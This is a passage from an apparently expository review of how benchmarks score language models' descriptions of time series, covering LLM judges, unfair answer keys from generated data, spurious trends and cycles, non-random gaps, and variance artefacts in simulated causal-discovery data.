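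For the other check, the researchers had GPT-5 make the same entailment judgements, because it handles paraphrases better. Its judgements put the models in the same order. This supports the ranking, but whichever judge is used, a description can still fail for adding a true detail.

A less strict method would split each description into separate claims and check whether the answer key entails each one. Precision would be the share of claims that the key entails, and recall would be the share of statements in the key that the description entails. The key for a generated series can include every feature the generator used, so a true detail is less likely to be counted as an invention.

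### Language models as judges

A language model can also check a description directly against the numbers. Sivalingam and colleagues tested this on 350 generated series, 50 for each of seven types of question, such as whether there is a spike or whether the volatility changes. For each series, a program wrote three explanations: a correct one with the true statistics, a partly correct one with altered numbers, and an incorrect one with the wrong pattern, such as no anomaly where there is one. The model received the series, the question and an explanation, but no answer key, and labeled the explanation 0, 1 or 2.

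In one example, the series jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35. The correct explanation gives the increase as 451.51%, and the partly correct one gives it as 470.4%. The judge has to calculate the percentage itself to tell them apart. This standard is stricter than the 10% tolerance of Yin and colleagues, which would accept 470.4% as correct.

The same three models also wrote their own explanations, which human experts scored. The table gives each model's average score across the seven types of question.

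| Model | Writes a correct explanation | Picks the correct one of three | Labels a single explanation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 81% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 46% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 45% | 29% |
| Guessing | Close to 0% | 33% | 33% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge explanations more reliably than they write them. The difference is clearest for volatility shifts. None of the models wrote a correct explanation of one, but Qwen3 8B picked the correct explanation 62% of the time.

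The comparison flatters the judges, though, because guessing helps them and doesn't help writers. A common correction is

(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Qwen3 8B's 75% for labelling becomes 63%, about the same as its 64% for writing. Its 81% for picking becomes 72%, so some advantage remains there. Llama 3.1 8B labels explanations less accurately than someone who gives every explanation the same label. Gemma 2 9B could process only the series of 100 steps, and its 40% on volatility shifts is too close to 33% to distinguish from guessing.

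The zero scores for writing about volatility also reflect strict marking. In one case, Qwen3 8B correctly wrote that the volatility decreases, but placed the change at step 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations. The experts marked the whole description incorrect, whereas scoring each claim separately would have given it credit for the direction.

Judges may also be able to score an explanation from its wording or the precision of its figures, without calculating anything from the series. In the published examples, an incorrect explanation begins "A comprehensive review of the series suggests", while the correct one says there is "a clear anomaly". For one volatility shift, the correct explanation gives the standard deviations to two decimal places (7.17 and 3.25) and the partly correct one gives them to one (7.0 and 3.7). Hiding the series from the judge would show how much these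 differences help.

*TSQueryBench*, a larger version that appeared at ICML 2026, covers 500 series, ten question types and six models. It still uses correct, partly correct and incorrect explanations.

Both versions use generated series so that the judge can be graded against known answers. The judge is intended for recorded series, which have no answer key and where a judge that works from the numbers alone would be valuable. But real descriptions contain errors other than altered percentages and denied anomalies, so a judge's accuracy on these prepared explanations may not carry over to text that another model wrote freely. To check that, people would have to label a sample of such text and compare their labels with the judge's.

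When a benchmark uses generated series, the researcher can give a judge the generating parameters in words and ask which of them the description states correctly. The judge then only has to compare two texts and doesn't need to read the series itself. Only the model under test has to do the difficult part, which is working out what the series contains.

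## When the series does not show the feature it was given

Checking a description against the generating parameters is fair only if a reader could have worked them out from the series, which isn't always possible. A generator with an upward slope in its settings can still produce sixty numbers that drift down, if the noise happens to be high at the start and low at the end. The case against treating the parameters as the right answer goes like this:

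1. The answer key records the generator's settings.
2. The model sees one realisation, the sequence of numbers from a single run.
3. Different settings can produce similar realisations, and some realisations are more probable under other settings than under the ones that produced them.
4. So a reader who always gives the answer that the numbers best support will sometimes contradict the key, and the benchmark will count this as an error.

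The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on how often a generated series looks different from the process that produced it. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) gives rates for scatterplots of two unrelated quantities. The slope of the fitted line differed from the true slope by at least 0.175 in 37.3% of simulated samples with 9 points and in 7.1% of those with 40. More data doesn't always help, though, because a random walk can wander far from where it started. *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (2024) points out that the average over many walks stays constant, but a single walk gives little information about that average.

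### How much noise hides a slope

Suppose a benchmark has series of 60 steps with noise of standard deviation 10. Half of them have an upward slope of 0.1 per step and half have none. The starting level varies, so the level of a series can't be used to tell whether it has a slope. The trend adds only 5.9 from the first step to the last, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise.

The best a reader can do is fit a straight line and look at its slope. The standard error of that slope is

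SE = σ / √(n(n² − 1) / 12) = 10 / √17,995 ≈ 0.075

The fitted slopes therefore scatter around 0.1 in one half of the series and around 0 in the other, and the two groups overlap a lot. In 9% of the series with an upward slope, the fitted line points down. The most accurate rule is to answer "trend" whenever the fitted slope is above 0.05, halfway between the two true values. This gives the right answer in

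Φ(0.05 / 0.075) ≈ 75%

of cases, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The 75% is the best possible score, the highest accuracy that any method could reach from the series alone. A model that scores 74% on this test is close to perfect.

The same idea works for any question. For each series, the generator's formulas determine how probable each answer is, given the numbers. The best reader picks the most probable answer, so

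best possible score = average over all series of the largest P(answer | series)

A series with a fitted slope of 0.03 has a 41% probability of having been generated with a trend and a 59% probability of having been generated without one. The best reader therefore answers "no trend", and the benchmark marks this wrong in 41% of such cases. The equivalent for forecasts is the lowest possible error that Tan and colleagues calculate.

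The problem disappears quickly as the slope grows:

| True slope | How often a 5% significance test detects it | Best possible accuracy at telling it from no slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the benchmark drew its slopes evenly from 0.1 to 1, the best possible score would be a little over 95%. Missing information would explain few of the errors overall, but most of those on the weakest slopes.

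The length of the series matters even more than the slope. With a slope of 0.1 and the same noise, the best possible accuracy is 59% for 30 steps and above 99% for 150. It also depends on what the reader knows in advance. If every series started at exactly 100, a reader could use the level, and the best possible accuracy for 60 steps would rise from 75% to 91%. If instead the slope could be 0.1 in either direction, it would fall from 75% to 67%. A best possible score therefore applies only to tests with the same settings.

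Fons and colleagues avoid this difficulty for trends because their trend formulas contain no noise. Their volatility series are another matter.

### Clusters that are too short to see

To check a series for the clustered volatility that Fons and colleagues generate with GARCH(1,1), a reader can square the returns, which removes their direction, and calculate how strongly each squared value correlates with the one before it. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the true correlation is

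ρ₁ = α(1 − αβ − β²) / (1 − 2αβ − β²) = 0.2 × 0.37 / 0.23 ≈ 0.32

Without clustering, the true correlation is 0, but the value calculated from n steps has a standard error of about 1/√n. This is 0.18 for 30 steps and 0.08 for 150, the shortest and longest series in the dataset. A correlation of 0.32 is less than two standard errors from zero in the shortest series and almost four in the longest. If the calculated values scattered evenly around 0.32, a 5% test would detect the clustering in about 42% of 30-step series and 98% of 150-step series. The 42% is probably too high, because the correlation depends on rare large returns and tends to come out too low in short series. A better test would also use the correlations between values further apart, which are 0.29 at two steps and 0.26 at three.

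No simple formula gives the best possible score here, but a program can estimate it. The program generates many series with and without clustering, calculates which of the two formulas is more likely to have produced each series, and counts how often the more likely formula is the correct one.

The recipe for the leverage effect, in which volatility rises after losses, may have a more basic flaw. Fons and colleagues write that they took the absolute values of the generated noise in all their volatility simulations, to keep volatility from going negative. If they did this to the random number that determines each return, the series would be labeled "leverage effect" but contain no losses. Its volatility would never rise, and would shrink from 0.1 to its minimum of 0.01 within seven steps.

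### Features that nobody put in

The opposite error, in which a series shows a trend, cycle or relationship that has no counterpart in the generator's settings, is at least as common. Statisticians have studied this for a century. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) begins with an example from recorded data. The death rate and the share of English marriages held in the Church of England both fell from 1866 to 1911, with a correlation of 0.95, and Yule thought it obvious that they had nothing to do with each other.

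To find out how such correlations arise, Yule generated series by hand. In one experiment he drew numbered cardboard counters from a bag, ten at a time, and added up the numbers step by step. He calculated 600 correlations between unrelated ten-step series of each kind:

| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 0.7% |
| Running totals of random numbers (random walks) | 12% |
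| Running totals of random walks | 58% |

Yin and colleagues use running totals of random walks as trends in MMTS-Bench, so two unrelated trends from their generator will often look closely related over a short stretch. Plain random walks can also look related when they are longer. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* describes a simulation with 100 pairs of independent random walks of 50 steps. The usual test statistic for a relationship should stay below 2 in about 95 of 100 unrelated pairs, but it stayed below 2 in only 23 and exceeded 7 in 19. Fons and colleagues ask models whether two series are correlated, and for a pair of random walks, "yes" can accurately describe the numbers even if the generator made each one separately.

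Random walks also look like trends. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks with no tendency to rise or fall, and the line accounted for about 44% of the variation on average, however long the walk was. The standard 5% test for a slope detects a trend in about 76% of random walks of 30 steps, 84% of those of 60 steps and 90% of those of 150. By comparison, in the noisy series above, the same test detected the real slope of 0.1 27% of the time. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, show that the detection rate for random walks approaches 100% as the walk gets longer.

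Whether a model is wrong to report a trend in a random walk depends on the question it was asked. Fons and colleagues ask whether the model can detect "a general upward or downward trend". In their prompts for step-by-step reasoning, they also advise it to compare the starting and ending points, because a large difference might indicate a trend. A random walk of 60 steps with a step size of 1 typically ends almost 8 away from where it began. A model that follows the advice will therefore often answer "yes", and an answer key based on the slope parameter would mark this as an error.

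Cycles can arise from randomness too. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Eugen Slutsky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and replaced each digit with the sum of ten consecutive ones. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so they have a correlation of 0.9, and the series moves in smooth waves. *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), the English version of his paper, plots a stretch of these sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves look strikingly alike. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Slutsky effect* (2009) calls his waves indistinguishable from real business cycles. The plot doesn't fully support that claim, because Slutsky could choose which 126 of about a thousand sums to show. But he didn't need to select for the waves themselves, which appear in any moving sum of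 random numbers.

An analyst can create a false cycle while trying to remove a trend. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves a remainder with an apparent period of 0.83 times the length of the series. In a 60-step series, the false cycle is about 50 steps long. One full wave is little evidence of a periodic pattern, but a model that has learned to look for "trend plus cycle" may well report a cycle.

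Fons and colleagues give the label "constant volatility" to a random walk plus noise. This is correct if volatility means the size of the changes from step to step, as it usually does in finance. It is less clearly correct under their own definition, the "degree of dispersion of a series over time". If the steps of the walk and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the series' distance from its starting level has a standard deviation of 1.4 at step 1 and 10 at step 100. On a plot, the long swings are much more visible than the small, even jitter that the label refers to. The description "It climbs, then falls back below its starting level" could fit such a series very well and still match nothing in the answer key.

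### When two descriptions are both right

Yule also imagined a cycle lasting many centuries, of which we have only a few decades of data, so the part we see is almost a straight line. The same happens when a generator uses a sine wave of amplitude 8 and period 600 but outputs only 60 steps. If those steps fall in the middle of a rise, the series climbs by about 4.9 and never departs from a straight line by more than 0.02. The key contains a cycle and no trend, but every competent reader would describe a steady rise.

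A milder version of this problem could occur in the data of Fons and colleagues, which include daily series with monthly cycles. A 30-day series contains only one such cycle, so the reader sees a single rise and fall and cannot tell that it would have repeated.

Phillips, Wang and Zhang discuss a much more general claim from earlier work by Phillips. A trending series can always be written in terms of other trending curves, so a line fitted to a random walk is, in a broad sense, an alternative "valid" representation of its path. This reasonably defends using the line to describe what a series did. But the two descriptions lead to different forecasts, because the line continues upward while the best forecast for a random walk is its latest value. A benchmark can therefore accept both as descriptions of the series, but not as the basis for forecasting it.

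Other conflicts come from overlapping categories. Fons and colleagues count a sudden, lasting jump in the mean as both an anomaly and a structural break. Such a jump also fits both options in their question about types of break. One option, "regime change", is a lasting shift in properties such as the mean, variance or autocorrelation, and is "often gradual". The other, "structural break", is an abrupt change to a new level or trend.

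A sudden change in variance is even more awkward. It fits the definition of a regime change, which mentions variance, but fits the other definition poorly because neither the level nor the trend changes. However, the generator's documentation lists variance shifts under parameter shifts, not regime changes. If the answer key follows the generator, a model that correctly applies the definitions in the prompt is marked wrong.

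Ordinary words cause similar trouble. "Steady" can mean that the values hardly change, that they change at a constant rate, or that they vary by a constant amount. "Rises steadily" is true of the trend in the earlier 60-step series with a slope of 0.5 and a twelve-step cycle, but false of the values, which fall by 13 between steps 3 and 9 even without noise. The detection question "can you detect any volatility in this time series?" is also ambiguous. Any series with noise has some volatility, so a model has to guess how much is enough for a yes.

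### Rereading the scores from 2024

The table gives the F1 scores that Fons and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2024, for detecting a feature and for naming its type.

| Feature | Detection, direct answer | Detection, step-by-step | Type, direct answer | Type, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Seasonality | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Anomalies | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
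| Volatility | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Structural break | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Stationarity | 0.33 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Fat tails | 0.39 | No score | – | – |

GPT-4's low scores in the lower half of the table may reflect visible features that it overlooked or features that weren't visible in the series. Fons and colleagues did not calculate a best possible score, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and the low scores alone don't show that GPT-4 was unable to do these tasks. The same doubt applies to its below-chance accuracy at matching volatility descriptions.

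Some of the failure was certainly due to the model. GPT-4 always answered "no" to questions about stationarity, even though the series clearly contained relevant information. Some of the non-stationary series, for example, combine a trend with a cycle, which looks nothing like noise around a fixed level.

GPT-4's improvement from 0.33 to 0.59 with step-by-step reasoning also supports this, because the series and the answer key stayed the same. However, a discrepancy in the paper weakens this evidence. According to the text, GPT-4 did not answer the stationarity questions when asked to reason, but the results include a score for them. If it answered only some of the questions, the 0.59 may come from an easier subset.

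The fat-tails score is harder to interpret. Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a common choice for fat-tailed data, produces values more than three standard deviations from the mean about four times as often as a normal distribution, but they are still rare. About 70% of 30-step series drawn from it contain none. For those series, "no" is a sensible answer to whether the data exhibit fat tails, regardless of the generator's settings. At 150 steps, 83% contain at least one such value, but so do 33% of normal series. GPT-4's tendency to answer "no" probably lowered its score on the longer series, but on the shortest ones even an expert might have done little better.

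For the type of volatility, we can estimate a minimum for the best possible score. One of the four types is increasing volatility, where the noise grows to six times its initial size. This is plain in a long series and visible in most short ones. Suppose the four types are equally common, and a reader recognises every case of increasing volatility but guesses among the other three. The reader's F1 would be 1 for increasing volatility and 1/3 for each of the others, which averages 0.5. The best possible score is therefore at least 0.5, minus a small deduction for the shortest series. GPT-4 scored 0.18 and the other four models scored between 0.07 and 0.15, all far below this, so missing information explains only part of the failure.

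GPT-4's score of 0.42 on types of structural break may have more to do with the definitions of those types. Guessing between two equally common options gives 0.5, and a model can easily score below that if it follows definitions that conflict with the answer key. GPT-3.5, generally the weaker model, scored 0.56.

### Making the answers fairer

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum signal-to-noise ratio, so that every feature in the key stands out. For a straight line in independent noise, with a known slope and an unknown starting level, the best possible accuracy at telling it from a flat series is

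Φ(√(n × SNR) / 2)

with SNR as a plain ratio of variances rather than in decibels. To make 99% accuracy possible, n × SNR has to be about 22. A series of 150 steps therefore needs a ratio of 0.14, but one of 30 steps needs 0.72. If the researcher used 0.14 for both, the best possible accuracy on the short series would be only 85%. A single cut-off for series of different lengths doesn't make them equally readable. It also doesn't work for volatility, where the pattern is in the noise itself.

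A high cut-off has a drawback too, because it removes the borderline cases that test whether a model expresses doubt or invents a trend. An alternative is to keep the hard series and report scores separately for each noise level. *DropoutTS* (2026) does this for forecasting, with nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. In its tests, the errors of standard forecasting models did not grow evenly with the noise. A score at one noise level can therefore be a poor guide to the score at the next, and an average over all levels does not show the level at which a model starts to fail.

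Researchers can also give the same series to a statistical test and to people, to show what scores are achievable. If people or a simple test get 90% right, the difficulty of the series can't explain why a model gets only 60%. But neither baseline is the best possible score. In the example with a slope of 0.1, a 5% significance test would be right in only 61% of cases, when 75% is possible, because its strict limit on false alarms makes it miss most of the real slopes. People may also miss features, as when two of van den Burg and Williams's five annotators missed a change in a generated series.

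The statistical test has to suit the question. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that standard tests discriminate poorly between a fixed trend and a random walk, but that the Durbin-Watson statistic is informative. To calculate it, an analyst fits a line, takes the remainders e_t and computes

DW = Σ(e_t − e_{t−1})² / Σe_t²

For a line with independent noise, the result is about 2. For a random walk of 60 steps, it is typically around 0.25 because neighbouring remainders are similar. A model with a calculator could therefore often recover the generator's label even when the walk looks like a trend. This is much harder if the noise around a real trend also has a long memory.

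Researchers disagree about how well corrections can fix the ordinary tests. Nelson and Kang found that a standard correction for correlated remainders only partly removed the bias towards finding a trend. In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, however, McCallum reports that corrected tests gave false alarms at close to the intended rate in simulations of several typical cases, and argues that a conscientious researcher would notice the warning signs in the remainders anyway. Both findings may be right, because McCallum's abstract concerns relationships between two random walks, while Nelson and Kang fitted a time trend to a random walk. Phillips, Wang and Zhang recommend a test that allows for correlations across a fixed share of the whole series. It controls false alarms for a single straight line but fails when the analyst fits many trend curves at once. For a benchmark, it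 is safer to run the chosen test on the generator's own trendless series first and count the false alarms.

A third remedy is to compute the label from the finished series. A series is then labelled "upward" if its fitted slope exceeds some cut-off, regardless of the slope parameter used to generate it. A random walk that happened to climb therefore gets the label most readers would choose. This suits questions about what the series did, but not questions about the process that generated it. In a 30-step series, for example, the estimated autocorrelation of the squared returns is so imprecise that a computed label for clustered volatility would be partly random.

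The researcher can keep the generator's label and discard the series that contradict it. In the example with a slope of 0.1, this removes the quarter of the trended series with a fitted slope below 0.05 and the quarter of the flat series with a fitted slope above it. A perfect score is then possible, but the remaining series are less noisy than the generator normally makes them. *Visual Belief Elicitation* describes a method for experiments with people that keeps the misleading samples and shows every participant the same number of them, at the rate that the true model would produce. In a benchmark, this would make scores comparable between versions while keeping the misleading series in the test, where they could have a separate score.

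The wording of the question can help, but only if the answer key changes with it. Questions in *TimeSeriesExam* often ask what is "likely", so the right answer is the option that is more probable given the numbers. The key, however, lists the generator that the program ran. When an unusual run makes another option more probable, the key's answer is wrong, though it would be right if the question asked which generator was used.

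When several answers are defensible, the answer key can include all of them. For the sine wave with a period of 600, it could include both "rising" and "part of a long cycle". For a sudden jump in the mean, it could include both "level shift" and "structural break". But each extra answer raises the chance of guessing correctly. If two of three options are acceptable, a random guess is right 67% of the time, so researchers should report the guessing rate next to the score.

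For doubtful cases, a benchmark could ask for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. In the example, the correct answer for a series with a fitted slope of 0.03 is a 41% chance of a trend, and a program can compare the model's answer with that figure. When the model writes a free description, a marker can accept a claim if it is true of either the generator or the series itself, and count an omission as an error only if the best possible reader would have found the feature.

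## How generated series differ from recorded ones

Even with a fair answer key, a generated test can be a poor guide to how well a model describes recorded series, the kind people want described. Recorded series contain difficulties that generators leave out, so a generated test may be too easy. Generators also produce regularities that recorded series lack, which a model may exploit.

### What the additive recipe misses

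The largest dataset in BEDTime contains recorded heart rates of newborns in intensive care. Each series covers ten minutes, with 300 values taken two seconds apart. People wrote the descriptions, which mention how much the heart rate varies and any episodes of bradycardia (a heart rate that is too low).

Suppose a baby's heart rate stays near 150 beats per minute, drops to 80 for twenty seconds and then recovers. A generator that adds together a trend, a cycle, an event and noise can imitate that shape with a flat trend at 150, no cycle, an event of −70 lasting ten steps and a little noise. The table lists the features of the recording that this imitation lacks.

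| | Recorded heart rate | Additive series |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of events | Drops often follow pauses in breathing and tend to come in clusters | The program picks a random position |
| Features that occur together | In a sick baby, drops may become more common while ordinary variation shrinks | The program sets events and noise separately |
| Change of regime | A baby's condition can worsen gradually over hours | The formula stays the same or switches at one step |
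| Measurement faults | A loose electrode can cause a false drop | Every value is correct |
| Gaps | Readings can fail when the baby moves | No value is missing |
| Sampling | Related measurements, such as blood tests, come at irregular times, and more often when staff are worried | All steps are equally long |
| Units and context | 80 is dangerously slow for a newborn but normal for a resting adult | 80 is only a number |

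Some generators include one or two of these complications. For example, Fons and colleagues model leverage by making volatility depend on earlier losses. But most generators set each feature separately, which is useful for testing.

Suppose 10% of recorded traces contain a drop, 20% have unusually low variation, and 8% have both. A generator that matches the first two frequencies but sets the features independently will produce both in only 2% of series. A model that reports low variation whenever it finds a drop, without checking the variation, will be right about the variation in 80% of the recorded traces with a drop but in only 20% of the generated ones. The generated series therefore make this flaw easier to detect, while the recorded traces show how often it leads to errors in practice.

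### Adding noise, gaps and length

Deliberately damaging the series can make a test more realistic. In the first version of BEDTime (2025), Sen and colleagues damaged the series in four ways and repeated their true/false and multiple-choice questions for each.

| Change | How they made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Added normal noise at nine levels | Accuracy fell steadily; text-only models soon scored below the guessing rate, while ChatTS held up comparatively well |
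| Missing values | Replaced 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of values, chosen at random, with a "not a number" marker | Text-only models were fairly stable up to 25%, with sharp falls from 50% |
| Stretching | Inserted extra points on straight lines between the existing ones | Text-only models got worse; ChatTS and ChatTime improved |
| Rescaling | Multiplied all values by a constant, at five levels | Little change |

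The 2026 version of the paper calls all approaches "clearly fragile" under such tests. That description fits the 2025 results for noise and heavy masking much better than those for rescaling and light masking.

The noise results are hard to interpret because the answer key stayed the same while the series changed. After a program adds a lot of noise to a smoothly rising series, "rises smoothly" no longer describes it well, and an option marked wrong, such as "fluctuates strongly", may be true. A model that describes the noisy series correctly can then score below the guessing rate, although unusable answers could also cause such a score.

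Heavy masking can also remove the feature that the model is supposed to describe. Masking half of the values at random deletes a one-step spike half the time. Masking 75% of a TRUCE series leaves three values, which can hardly show where a rise began, while a SUSHI series would still have 512. Some of the fall in scores at 50% masking and above may therefore reflect lost information, but we can't tell how much without knowing the best possible score at each level.

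For text-only models, the points inserted by stretching each take more tokens because they have more decimal places. To separate this effect from that of length, Sen and colleagues multiplied the stretched values by 100 to turn them into whole numbers. This helped every model they tested except Qwen2.5-14B, so the extra decimal places explain part of the decline. Stretching adds no new information, whereas a sensor that takes readings twice as often also records fluctuations that the slower one missed.

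### Gaps that are not random

Sen and colleagues' program removes values uniformly at random, so the gaps have no structure, although they call the masking "structured missingness". High and low values are equally likely to be removed, so the remaining values are still a fair sample of the series. A recorded series can lose high values in particular, for example when a sensor fails under load.

For example, suppose the hourly traffic on a road follows this formula, where h is the hour of the day:

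cars per hour = 500 + 400 cos(2π(h − 17)/24)

Traffic peaks at 900 cars at 17:00 and falls to 100 at 5:00. If the counter stops working whenever more than 800 cars pass in an hour, it loses the five hours from 15:00 to 19:00 every day. The table compares this with losing five hours chosen at random each day.

| | Complete series | Five random hours lost | Hours above 800 cars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
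| Share of values missing | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Average over many days | 500 | About 500 | 402 |
| Highest recorded count | 900 | 900 on 79% of days | 783 |
| Busiest recorded hour | 17:00 | 17:00 on 79% of days | 14:00 and 20:00, equally |

With random gaps, the chance that a week of data misses the 17:00 peak on all seven days is about 1 in 60,000. With the overloaded counter, the peak is missing every day, so more weeks of data don't help. A model could describe the remaining readings accurately and still wrongly report that traffic on the road is heaviest at 14:00 and 20:00.

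Statisticians call such values "missing not at random", meaning the chance of a gap depends on the value that would have been there. The share of missing values is then a poor measure of difficulty. Here the share is below the 25% at which text-only models did fairly well in BEDTime, but the gaps hide the most important feature of the series.

A researcher could add such gaps to synthetic data by passing a complete generated series through a simulated counter that fails above 800, and keeping both versions. The answer key could then include the true peak and the fact that the surviving data do not show it. The best answer would mention that the counter stops every afternoon and that the true peak may lie in the gap. To design such a test, however, the researcher has to know how real sensors fail.

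### Regularities that only the generator produces

Generators also introduce patterns of their own. They draw slopes from a fixed range, choose features independently and often leave clues to those features in the size of the numbers. In the trend data of Fons and colleagues, the first value is enough to tell a rising straight line from a rising quadratic curve. The best-documented example of such a clue misleading a line of research comes from causal discovery, which uses data to infer how variables influence one another.

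Researchers in causal discovery usually represent causes as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. They rarely know the true graph for recorded data, so they test their methods on simulated data. A program draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random strength and generates the variables in order, from causes to effects. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, and the later GOLEM both did remarkably well on such data.

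Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to the variances. The reason is visible in a chain of three variables, A → B → C, where each arrow has a strength of 1.5 and each variable has its own noise with variance 1:

- A = noise, so its variance is 1
- B = 1.5A + noise, so its variance is 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25
- C = 1.5B + noise, so its variance is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31

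Variance grows along the causal order because each effect inherits variation from its causes and adds its own. Sorting the variables by variance is therefore enough to recover that order.

In the simulations, arrow strengths were commonly drawn evenly from 0.5 to 2, with a random sign. Two thirds of them then exceed 1 in size, which usually makes the effect more variable than its cause. For weaker arrows, the effect's own noise often adds enough variance to do the same. To measure this pattern, Reisach and colleagues introduced varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives the correct order, 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order, and 0 means that the order is exactly reversed. The average in their linear simulations was above 0.94.

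Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately simple method. It sorts the variables by variance and uses a standard regression to decide which variables earlier in that order influence each later one. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM on the simulated data.

The decisive test used standardised data, in which every variable is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Standardising leaves the causal relations intact but removes the differences in variance. On these data, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in all variables performed far worse, and the simple method did no better than choosing a random order.

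Variance depends on the units of measurement. If A is a length in metres with a variance of 1, converting it to centimetres gives it a variance of 10,000. Sorting by variance would then put A last instead of first, although the causal relationships are the same. On a recorded dataset of protein signals, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57, and the methods did not show the consistent advantage they had on simulated data.

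Even after standardising, the direction of the chain above is easier to guess than it should be, because rescaling doesn't change correlations. The correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C, because noise makes up a smaller part of each later variable. Reisach and colleagues showed that a simple rule based on this pattern does better than chance even on standardised data.

### The replies

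*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* led to a debate about why the methods failed and what realistic data would look like. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) extended the criticism by manipulating the variances to control which graph NOTEARS predicts.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, disputed the varsortability explanation. In their three-variable example, the variances always increase along the causal order, yet both NOTEARS and the equal-noise version of GOLEM reverse one of the three arrows, so high varsortability is not enough for these methods to succeed. They suggested that the collapse occurs because the mathematical guarantee behind NOTEARS requires all variables to have similar noise variances, and standardising makes them unequal. In simulated graphs with 50 variables, the largest noise variance after standardising was about 2,000 times the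 smallest.

Both sides agree that the methods do badly on standardised data. Whether the methods relied on rising variances or on equal noise, their high scores depended on a property of the simulation that people usually can't check in recorded data. The objection of Ng and colleagues therefore changes the explanation for those scores more than it changes the lesson for benchmarks.

*Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) asked whether recorded time series have the same pattern. Lohse and Wahl adapted the measure to time series and applied it to data from a 2019 competition on causal discovery in climate science. The winning team had exploited this kind of scale information. They also found two kinds of recorded data with known causes, which are rare. One consists of extreme flows at stations along rivers, where water flows from one station to the next. The other comes from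 the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device whose builders know what affects what.

| Data | Varsortability |
|---|---|
| Competition, linear simulations | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Competition, imitations of weather data | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Competition, imitations of climate data | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Rivers | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| Causal Chamber | 0.78 to 1.00 |

The recorded datasets have values at opposite extremes. The Danube data have a value of 0.07, so a method that orders stations by increasing variance would get almost every connected pair the wrong way round. Lohse and Wahl hypothesize that extreme flows affect the water's speed less where the river is wider. They conclude that scale may contain real information about causes and that researchers should not discard it as arbitrary.

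Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, argue instead that a general tendency for variances to rise is "nonphysical" and does not belong in a benchmark. Wahl co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible. A particular river or device can have a strong pattern for physical reasons, but there is no basis for giving all simulated datasets the same pattern.

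The pattern was difficult to remove. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024), Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues standardise each variable as soon as the program has generated it, before it can influence the next. This stops the variance from building up and greatly weakens a related pattern, in which later variables are easier to predict from the others. But Herman and colleagues found that in graphs with many arrows, the new procedure creates the opposite pattern, with later variables harder to predict. They argue that a mild tendency in that direction is realistic, and propose their own generator, which also works for time series. A 2025 method for irregularly sampled series, *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees*, follows their design principles and reports results for different strengths of the pattern.

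None of these studies involved descriptions, but their checks would be easy to copy. A researcher can write a simple program that uses only a property that might give away the answer, such as the first value or the overall variance, and give it the same questions as the language model. If the program scores just as well, the model's score is weak evidence that it recognises shapes. The researcher can then rescale the series and test the model again, though rescaling may leave other clues, as it does in causal discovery. For example, the noiseless trend lines of Fons and colleagues stay smooth at any scale.

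### Measuring how realistic a generator is

Researchers can compare generated and recorded series on many properties at once. In *GRATIS*, Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019) generate series with mixture autoregressive models, in which each value depends on earlier values through one of several formulas, which the program picks at random at each step. They then study how diverse the series are and how much of a "feature space" the series cover.

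In a feature space, each series is a point whose coordinates are numbers computed from it, using the same list of features for every series. These features can be any statistics of the series, not only the kinds of features a description mentions. If the recorded and generated series lie in different regions, the generator is unrealistic in at least one of the computed features. If large parts of the recorded region have no generated points nearby, the test leaves out those kinds of series.

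Two common coordinates are the strength of the trend and the strength of the seasonality. A program first splits the series into trend T, cycle S and remainder R, and then calculates

strength of trend = 1 − Var(R) / Var(T + R)

strength of seasonality = 1 − Var(R) / Var(S + R)

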